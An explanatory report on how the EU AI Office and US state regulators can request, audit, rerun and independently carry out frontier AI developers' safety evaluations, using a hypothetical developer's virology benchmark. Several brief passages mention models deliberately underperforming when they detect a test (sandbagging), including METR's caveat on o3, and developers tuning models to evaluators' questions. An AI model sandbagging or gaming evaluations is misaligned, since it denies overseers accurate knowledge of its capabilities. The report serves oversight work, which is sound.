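# How regulators can demand, check and rerun AI developers' evaluations

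## What developers record about their evaluations and how it can be checked

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google evaluate their most capable models, often called frontier models, before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. They mostly design, run and score these tests themselves. Governments now rely on the results. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) to evaluate them for large-scale risks. This is one of four duties listed in an account of the EU rules by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Regulators must therefore decide how far to trust a company's own finding that its model is safe enough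 to release.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists powers to demand documents, test models and request corrective measures. California requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their assessments and forbids false statements about risk. New York's law covers developers' records of their tests and creates an office to supervise the developers. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. In all three states, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large one also has over $500 million in yearly revenue. State attorneys general can subpoena documents.

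Other government bodies test models only where the developer agrees. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, found that officials had disclosed neither the document nor its metrics.

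### From 200 questions to "below our risk threshold"

An imaginary developer, Merrow, is about to release a model called Merrow-3. In its frontier framework, the document in which a large developer says how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, Merrow promises extra safeguards for any model that can troubleshoot laboratory work as well as a trained virologist, because a novice trying to make a biological weapon would otherwise lack that help. Merrow pays biologists to write 200 test questions, each of which describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. A group of virologists averages 65% on the test, and Merrow uses that score as its threshold.

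Merrow's engineers then choose how to put the questions to the model. They can test the version with safety training or a "helpful-only" version without it. They also choose a scaffold (the prompts, tools and software around the model) and how many attempts the model gets. Suppose they allow one attempt per question and no web search, and have a second AI model mark the answers. Merrow-3 gets 96 of the 200 right, or 48%. The company announces, "Merrow-3 remains below our risk threshold for biological weapons."

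Real judgements of this kind usually rest on several tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places that model below the company's threshold for helping to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, though "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion about that model, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses.

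Rerunning a benchmark cannot always confirm or refute a developer's conclusion about risk. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the point where benchmark scores could no longer rule out Anthropic's next risk level for automated AI research. Anthropic still ruled that level out, mainly on the basis of qualitative impressions and a survey of its own employees.

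### Where the record sits

An evaluation record is everything a developer keeps or publishes about a test, and most of it never becomes public. Outsiders see the system card (or model card), a report that accompanies a release. The format grew out of a 2019 proposal for documenting much simpler models, and *EvalCards* (2025) criticizes the format for not prescribing how to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring method. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that such reports frequently omit basic details of method. Some developers also alter published benchmarks. OpenAI turned a multiple-choice biology test into an open-ended one for its o3 model, which made the test harder and arguably better, but a reader who missed the change would wrongly compare the score with those from the multiple-choice version.

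A regulator may receive a fuller, confidential document. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, though the office may allow a short delay. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, the report contains all evaluation results relevant to the risks, an account of how the developer ran and scored each test, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation, and the developer's reasons for finding the risk acceptable. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it, and the public gets at most a summary.

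The internal logs behind both documents contain Merrow's 200 questions, the model's full answers, the marks, the code and settings, any runs that the engineers discarded, and the memos in which staff argued about what the results meant. At Anthropic, testing teams write a capabilities report, a separate team critiques it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" use the report and the critique to make a decision.

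### Four ways to check, and what each can miss

A regulator who doubts Merrow's sentence can make an information request, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. It can audit the evaluation, examining how Merrow did the work and whether the records support the conclusion. It can rerun the test on the same model with Merrow's own materials. Or it can commission or conduct an independent evaluation, with a test that someone other than Merrow designs and runs. (Usage varies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "audit" for a wider examination of a company's safety claims and practices, which may include new tests.)

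| Error at Merrow | Information request | Audit | Rerun | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported score | Supplies the logs to compare | Catches it | Catches it if the gap is too big for chance | Seldom catches it |
| Badly designed test | Supplies the questions | Catches it, given subject experts | Repeats the flaw | Can catch it |
| Weak effort to draw out ability | Supplies the settings | Finds the weakness but not its size | Repeats the weakness | Can measure it |
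| Unsupported conclusion | Supplies the reasoning | Catches it | Misses it | May produce contrary evidence |

Suppose Merrow-3 got 134 of 200 answers right, which is 67% and over the threshold, but someone copied an older model's score into the system card. An auditor with the logs could find the error by counting the correct answers. A rerun would also expose it, after allowing for chance, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. For a reported score near 48% on 200 questions, the standard deviation of a single run is at most √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, and that of the difference between two runs is at most about 5. A rerun score of 51% would therefore not be evidence against Merrow, while 67% would need explaining. An independent evaluation uses different questions, so its score could differ even if the reported one were correct.

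Such errors do happen, though the known ones are small. Anthropic lowered a web-search score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better detector found three more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Anyone who had repeated that test from the uncorrected text would have run a different test. Anthropic published these corrections itself, and they are little evidence about errors that nobody looked for. Counting answers also wouldn't help if a company had doctored its logs. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that could rule out significant deception by the company, and judge that such audits are not yet feasible.

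A rerun can mislead if the test is badly designed. If Merrow's questions reward textbook recall, or the marking model fails answers that a virologist would accept, a rerun will return something close to 48% again and appear to confirm the first result. To find such flaws, an auditor has to read enough of the questions and answers. Suppose the marking model wrongly failed 20 of the 200 answers, so that the true score was 58%. Five answers drawn at random would include none of those 20 about 59% of the time. The samples in an EU Model Report can therefore show the AI Office what a test is like but cannot validate its marking, though the code lets the office ask for more.

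Weak effort is harder to see. Testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an evaluation group, in which differences in elicitation on certain tasks changed results far more than switching between model versions did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability result is a lower bound. Merrow has shown that its model can score at least 48%, but the claim in its system card requires that nobody could get it to 65%. An auditor can point out that one attempt without web search was a weak effort, but only a new test will show what the model does with ten attempts and a search engine. Even a higher score on that test would only raise the lower bound, and some models may underperform on purpose when they detect a test.

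Finally, a developer's conclusion may not follow from its results even if every number is right. A score on written questions does not settle whether a novice with Merrow-3 would get further in a real laboratory. Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to an earlier change to the same threshold. He wrote that the new wording was strictly harder for a model to meet, and that Anthropic's system card called the change a clarification while its policy called it a revision. Martino Lena sees a general gap, in that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. An audit is the natural place to ask about such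 choices, but an auditor also needs a standard for judging the answers, and for many of these choices no agreed standard exists.

### Black-box and white-box access

What a tester can find also depends on how far into the model the developer lets them. With black-box access a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, as any customer does. White-box access opens the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal states, and lets the tester fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, source code and the findings of internal evaluations. (Others count source code as white-box.)

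If Merrow-3 declines a virology question, a black-box tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or sits behind a filter that blocked the answer. A white-box tester can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and ask again. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test inputs can adjust the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because queries yield direct evidence about the specific system under audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' reasons why a regulator should want more. An audit of Merrow's paperwork may need no access to the model. A rerun needs the exact version and scaffold that Merrow used, and an independent evaluation gains the most from white-box access.

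### Why check, and why hold back

The most obvious reason to check Merrow's evaluations is that Merrow wants to sell Merrow-3. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who compete on capability and speed while judging whether their own product is too dangerous to release, and whose safety teams are under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of doubts. Outside testers at the British and American government institutes have already found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

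Selective reporting is a subtler worry, since every published number can be true. Merrow might run five sets of questions and publish only the most reassuring results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers to disclose such "file-drawer" risks, and whether their results come from a version other than the one on sale. McCaslin and colleagues point to developers who report only results with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it would be once someone finds a way around them. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the pharmaceutical company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Those cases show that commercial motives can lead companies to mislead, but they aren't evidence that any AI developer has done so. By contrast, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 counted the scores of every snapshot it had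 tested during training, so a strong result from an earlier version still affected the assessment. Many of the problems will be ordinary mistakes by people working to a launch date.

Developers have good reasons to resist some of this. Test materials and training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a weapons evaluation could help someone build a weapon. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. These are mostly reasons not to publish material or copy it carelessly, and they apply less to a regulator reading logs under a duty of confidence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party who attests to them publicly. Casper and colleagues describe ways to let a tester run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights.

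Cost and delay are harder to solve through engineering. Deeper checks cost more, and if only careful developers submit to them, their rivals avoid the expense. The European Commission's code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic published its system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 1 and 22 September 2026, fifteen weekdays apart. A tester who needed 20 business days and started on the first model the day its card appeared would still have been testing it when the second card was published.

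## The EU's power to demand documents and information

Anyone who doubts Merrow's 48% will want to see the logs first. In the EU, the legal route to them is *Article 91* of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Only the Commission can enforce this part of the Act, and *Article 88, EU AI Act* requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office.

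### Who must answer, and with what

A provider that places a model on the EU market must answer the Commission's requests, wherever its headquarters are. What the Commission can ask for depends partly on the paperwork the Act already requires. According to a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Open-source models without systemic risk need only the copyright policy and the summary. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in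 the American state laws.

Under Article 91 the Commission may request any of the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require. It may also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This second power matters more for checking evaluations, because a provider could argue that raw model outputs, discarded test runs and internal memos are not documents the Act required it to draw up. The provider's best ground for objecting is that the information isn't necessary. Merrow could say that the Commission needs only a sample of transcripts to judge its evaluation. The power took effect only in August 2026, so courts have had little time to settle how strictly to read "necessary".

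In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for replying. A provider that needs longer can ask for an extension, with reasons, before the deadline passes. Its lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains fully responsible for it. Article 91 contains no exception for business secrets, so a provider cannot withhold a test just because it is commercially sensitive, but it is protected by limits on what the Commission may disclose afterwards.

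### What leads to a request

Most questions will probably never lead to a formal request. The European Commission's FAQ page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers reserved for when those dialogues are not enough. Article 91 adds an optional step in between. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, but the provider cannot insist on one.

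Others can prompt the Commission to request information. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts may ask it to seek information that the panel needs for its tasks. The panel must substantiate its case, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. The AI Office then assesses whether to issue the request, according to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, which reproduces the rules for the panel. The panel therefore cannot compel a company to answer. It can apply more pressure by issuing a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. According to the Future of Life Institute, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National market surveillance authorities may also ask the Commission to act, and companies that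 build products on a model may complain about its provider.

### How signing the Code of Practice changes the scrutiny

Signing the Code of Practice changes how the Commission supervises a developer, but it does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and says it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the code. The Future of Life Institute expects complaints and alerts from outsiders to matter more as a result.

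Christoph (2026) noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published in the online magazine Lawfare, that providers that have not signed the code can expect more requests, and more detailed ones. He named Meta as the most prominent company outside the code at the time. The difference is partly because the AI Office already has more information about signatories. A signatory's Model Report lists its evaluations and includes sample outputs, so the office can ask for the rest of a particular test. It may first have to ask a non-signatory which tests exist.

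Signing the code doesn't excuse a company from answering an Article 91 request. It may affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take commitments made in the code into account, but the Act doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that had kept its commitments would presumably argue for a lower fine, and the Commission could treat a broken commitment as a reason to increase it.

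Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed in August 2026 that that summer's amendments to the Act did not change this date. The grace period applies to each model separately. If Merrow launched Merrow-1 in 2024 and Merrow-3 in 2026, the Commission can demand the evaluation record for Merrow-3 now, even though Merrow-1 is still in its grace period.

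### From a request to an order

If the answers reveal a problem, the Commission can turn to Article 93, which lets it request "measures". The word "request" is misleading here, since the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there);
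- measures to reduce a risk, where the Commission has tested the model itself under Article 92 and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The list omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. Read literally, the list gives the Commission no direct way to order a provider to redo a weak evaluation. The Commission could instead fine the provider for breaching Article 55, run its own tests on the model and then demand safeguards, or restrict sales. The omission may be a drafting accident, and the Commission might be able to rely on the duty to cooperate with it in Article 53, but a provider's lawyers would cite the omission in objecting to such an order.

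A case can also end by agreement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Such a settlement may produce better safeguards sooner than a long dispute would. But it may leave open whether the developer's reported score was right, which is a problem if others are relying on that score.

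The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for cases about general-purpose models and took effect on 10 August 2026. In an emergency, it allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. An alarming test result would therefore not be enough if the provider appeared to have followed the rules.

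Three civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure the Act is fully enforced, in an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations.

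### How large a fine can be

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for providers with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to answer a request for documents or information properly, failed to carry out a measure under Article 93, or refused access to a model for testing.

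Christoph wrongly gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or deny access. Article 101 sets the same maximum, 3% or €15 million, for all four breaches. The lower figure probably comes from Article 99, a separate list of penalties. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows it there as the maximum for giving misleading information to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. For a company the size of Alphabet, whose 3% Christoph puts at over €9 billion, the mistake would understate the maximum by about €6 billion. If the maximum fine for hiding a bad result were a third of that for the breach it would reveal, some companies might prefer to hide the result. Under Article 101 the maximums are equal, although the Commission could still set a smaller fine for a poor answer than for a dangerous breach.

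The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the fine, and must keep the fine proportionate. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The provider's defence

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it "preliminary findings", a provisional account of the case against it, and give it a chance to respond. The Commission's implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing and limits the reply to 50 pages, excluding annexes that serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. Article 94 also gives providers more general rights from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance of products. Under these, an authority must give the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is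 urgent, hear the company first.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets redacted. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, but they may not share the contents with their client. This would matter if, for example, the Commission had compared Merrow's test with a competitor's. The internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel remain confidential, except where the Commission needs them to prove an infringement.

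The same protection covers material that a provider has handed over, but the Commission may set a deadline for the provider to mark its secrets, justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted version. If the provider misses that deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counting from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Steps that restart this period include an information request, a request for access to a model and an invitation to a structured dialogue. Restarts can extend the limit to at most ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

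The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks binding commitments, if the systemic risk from the model changes significantly, or if the decision to close it was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A developer that avoided a fine by providing a selective set of logs could therefore still have its case reopened.

### The Omnibus and AI systems

All of this concerns models, which the AI Act treats separately from the AI systems that contain them, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office new responsibilities for AI systems, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The office has exclusive authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group provides both the model and the system.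 It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include systems under certain product safety laws and systems for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and courts.

This role gave the AI Office powers that are in some ways stronger than its powers over models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the new text, which lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve documents. The institute's *Article 75c* covers the penalties.

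| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | Any Article 91 request | Only a request made by formal decision |
| Inspection of premises | No power in Article 91 | Yes, within the EU |
| Order to preserve records | No power in Article 91 | Yes |
| Highest fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
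| Daily penalties until a company complies | No express power in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Detailed procedural rules | In force since August 2026 | In draft in November 2026 |

Article 91 states that a model provider "shall supply" the information requested, and it does not distinguish between requests a provider may decline and requests it must answer. The law does make that distinction for AI systems, where a company may decline a "simple request" but not a request by decision. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office titled its first requests to model providers, in August 2026, "Simple request for information". A provider that read this title as permission not to answer would be taking a considerable risk.

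A developer such as Merrow, which sells its own chatbot built on its own model, is subject to both sets of powers. If the AI Office suspected that the chatbot broke the rules, it could order Merrow to preserve its records and could inspect an office in Dublin. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act includes the duties on models, so an evaluation log found while inspecting the chatbot might be usable in a case about the model. That reading is plausible but untested. An American developer may also keep few of its logs in Europe, although Article 75a permits remote inspections as well.

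The implementing regulation of July 2026 does not cover these cases about AI systems. The Omnibus calls for a separate regulation, and on 19 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute broadly supported the draft's rules on access to the file and limitation periods, but asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

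### A request for the transcripts behind a score

Suppose Merrow has signed the code. Its Model Report to the AI Office gives the virology score of 48%, or 96 correct answers out of 200, and includes five answers drawn at random. A biologist at the office thinks the marking model wrongly failed one of the five. If it wrongly failed a fifth of all the answers, Merrow-3's true score would be 136, or 68%, which is above Merrow's threshold of 65%. One error in five is weak evidence of the true error rate, which could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 70%, but it is a good reason to look at the other 195 answers.

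The office raises the matter informally. Merrow replies that the transcripts are sensitive and offers ten more samples. On 1 March 2027 the Commission sends a formal request. It cites Article 91 as the legal basis and states that the purpose is to assess whether Merrow evaluated the model as Article 55 requires. It asks for the full answers to all 200 questions, the mark for each, the code and settings, and the date and score of every other run of this test on any version of Merrow-3. It sets a deadline of 31 March and warns of fines under Article 101.

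The Commission could easily forget to request the last item on the list, and would have to know enough about testing to ask for it. If its letter asked only for the transcripts behind the published score, Merrow could send those without mentioning four other runs, and its answer might still be complete.

Merrow uploads the files on 31 March. (If a file won't open, the Commission treats it as not received, but must let Merrow correct the problem.) Biologists at the office re-mark the answers and find that the marking model wrongly failed 38 of them. Merrow-3 got 134 right, or 67%. Merrow answered the request honestly, so it committed no offence in doing so. The Commission could still open a case on whether the faulty marking breached Article 55, but would have to show that Merrow was at least negligent. It could not yet demand new safeguards under the second item in Article 93, because re-marking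 old transcripts is probably not an evaluation under Article 92. Merrow might prefer to end the matter by offering the safeguards itself, as binding commitments.

Suppose instead that the 48% was correct, but Merrow left one run off its list. In that run, an earlier version of Merrow-3 scored 66% with web search. An employee tells the AI Office. The Commission can pursue Merrow for supplying incomplete information, whether or not the published score was accurate. It opens proceedings and sends Merrow its preliminary findings. Merrow has at least 21 days to reply. Merrow argues that the earlier version was a different model and that an engineer left the run out by mistake. The first argument is weak, because the letter covered "any version". The second may not help either, because negligence is enough for a fine.

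If Merrow's turnover in the previous year was €2 billion, the fine can be up to €60 million. Under the mistaken 1% figure, the maximum would have been €20 million. The actual fine could be far lower for a single omission that Merrow quickly corrected. The Commission has five years from the day of the incomplete answer, until the end of March 2032, to impose the fine. Each new request or other formal step in the case restarts the five years, but the Commission cannot impose the fine after the end of March 2037.

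If Merrow had falsified the transcripts themselves, the Commission could fine it for that too, but someone would first have to discover it, perhaps by asking the model the same questions.

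## The EU's power to test a model itself

The AI Office could re-mark Merrow's transcripts to find out whether Merrow scored its virology test correctly, but not to find out how Merrow-3 would do with ten attempts per question and a search engine, because Merrow never tried that. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the office run such a test itself and require Merrow to provide access to the model. The Commission needs such a test before it can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk.

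### When the AI Office may test a model

*Article 92* lets the AI Office test any general-purpose model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. If the Act classes a model as having systemic risk, the office may also test it to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without having to request documents first.

Article 92 does not define "insufficient", so a provider facing a compliance check could argue that the office should have requested more information before asking for the model. The argument would probably fail in Merrow's case, since documents can't supply the result of a test that nobody ran. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology trade association's response to the draft implementing regulation, asked for a clear rule that access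 to a model is a last resort, but the Commission did not add one.

Before testing for either purpose, the office must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The board gives advice but cannot veto a test.

Article 92 lets the AI Office investigate systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The office can start without an alert, and it does not have to test a model when it receives one. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 experts in June 2026. Most work in universities, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported when the Commission created the panel that members cannot work for a model provider or have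 a contract with one during their two-year term.

The office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before it requests access. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted this step to be compulsory, arguing that a provider's explanations might make intrusive access unnecessary, but the Commission left it optional. BSA's argument may be right, but a compulsory dialogue would also delay every test and alert the provider early to the office's concerns.

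### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which customers' software sends inputs to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation is more specific. The Commission must issue a decision that specifies the means, tools, components and conditions of access, with a deadline. The access may include:

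- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a test;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and possibly more.

Employee-level access would make a large difference at Merrow because its researchers can use the helpful-only version, inspect the model's internal states and fine-tune it. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked the Commission to state explicitly that its powers cover versions without safeguards. The adopted regulation has no such sentence, but employee-level access should cover any version that staff already use. It is less clear that the Commission could make Merrow create a helpful-only version if none existed. The Commission's own testers might be able to create one if they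 had access to the weights.

The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would be such a constraint, and a slow connection might be too. The Commission can set a minimum speed in its decision. If the office wanted ten answers to each of 200 questions under five settings, it would need 10,000 answers. Collecting them would take more than three months at 100 answers a day, but only two days at 5,000. The word "materially" presumably allows precautions that do not spoil the test, such as making evaluators work in a secure room.

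Access to weights drew some of the strongest objections. BSA argued that regulators otherwise expect developers to guard their weights closely, and that other governments, including hostile ones, would cite the EU's demand as a precedent for their own. It proposed testing through a controlled API or in a secure computing environment that leaves the weights in the developer's custody. Uuk replied to the general worry with an example from the evaluation group METR. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup was not robust to "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model) and that it had limited access to information needed to interpret the results.

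The Commission could specify that its testers fine-tune and inspect Merrow-3 on Merrow's own machines, without taking a copy of the weights. This would meet much of BSA's concern about theft and still let the testers look for sandbagging. But the regulation does not require the Commission to choose the safest workable arrangement, and a provider that wanted to insist on one would have to rely on the general principle of proportionality in EU law.

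BSA also pointed out that many providers do not own the computers their models run on. If Merrow rents servers from a cloud company, it may have no right to give officials access to them. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, may have thousands of hosts that the provider has never dealt with. BSA proposed that officials have access only to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the Commission did not adopt this limit. For open-weight models, lack of access to the hosts' machines may matter little, since the office can download the model and run it on its own.

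### How the rules changed between draft and adoption

The Commission published a draft in March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the regulation on 20 July. PPC Land (2026), a news site covering digital marketing, quoted the draft at length, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarized the provisions on access. The main changes to the rules on testing were these:

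| | Draft | Adopted regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the access requested | No express link to the purpose of the test | Must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and expressly not a maximum |
| Provider's logs of the Commission's access | Commission may have them disabled and removed | Commission may have them disabled |
| When the provider must give access | "In a timely and effective manner" | Without undue delay and by a set deadline |
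| Experts' past contracts with providers | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal route | Provider may submit reasoned observations |

Industry got less than it asked for on access and more on the choice of experts. Several commenters wanted access to be "necessary and proportionate" to the evaluation's objectives, but the Commission chose "appropriate", which is a weaker limit. For example, access to a model's weights may be appropriate for detecting sandbagging even if a well-designed API test would have been enough. BSA asked the Commission to delete employee-level access, but the adopted wording makes clear that the Commission can require access beyond that level.

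BSA also wanted officials to be able to inspect the system's state but not modify it, because Article 92 is a power to evaluate a model, not to intervene in how it operates. The Commission kept "modify" but tied it to interaction with the model. That wording fits an experiment where a tester changes the model's instructions or internal states and observes the effect. It would be hard to read it as allowing officials to change the product Merrow's customers are using.

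AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, objected that a provider could not contest the terms of access before complying with them. The adopted rules did not add a way to do this. A provider could presumably challenge the decision in the EU courts, but under the EU treaties a challenge does not automatically suspend a decision. Unless Merrow persuaded a judge to suspend it, the company would have to comply while the case went on or risk a fine.

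### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported the rule because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. For example, if Merrow could read the office's questions, it could train the model to refuse just those questions, and later tests would make the model look safer than it was.

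CCIA Europe objected that providers of models with systemic risk have a legal duty to protect those models against theft, and need logs to do so. Without logs, Merrow might not notice if someone stole an evaluator's password and used it to reach Merrow-3's weights. BSA added that a provider without logs cannot verify that officials used their access only for the stated purpose. It suggested that both sides agree on a logging protocol.

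Actuaries use general-purpose models to price insurance and manage risk, but they don't sell them. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) noted that inspectors normally keep an audit trail, and that disabling the logs could make it harder for the Commission to show what it had done. This is a serious problem for enforcement, because if the Commission restricted sales of Merrow-3 over its test results, Merrow's lawyers would ask for the exact inputs, settings and outputs, and the Commission would need its own records.

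The phrase "to the extent necessary" allows a compromise. Merrow could log which account connected and when, without recording the questions or answers, while the office kept its own complete log. The regulation does not require the office to keep one, though it would be careless not to.

Disabling logs also only partly keeps a test secret. Merrow would know about the test because the Commission has to tell it in the access decision, and it could in principle serve a specially prepared model to the Commission's account. The office could check for this by asking some of the same questions through an ordinary customer account. Differences in the answers would need explaining, although some could simply result from different filters on the two accounts.

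### Who does the testing

The office's own staff can run an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts in one of three ways. It can publish a call for applicants with selection criteria and keep a standing list of those who qualify, so that it doesn't need a new competition each time. It can buy the work under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Or it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which would probably be quickest.

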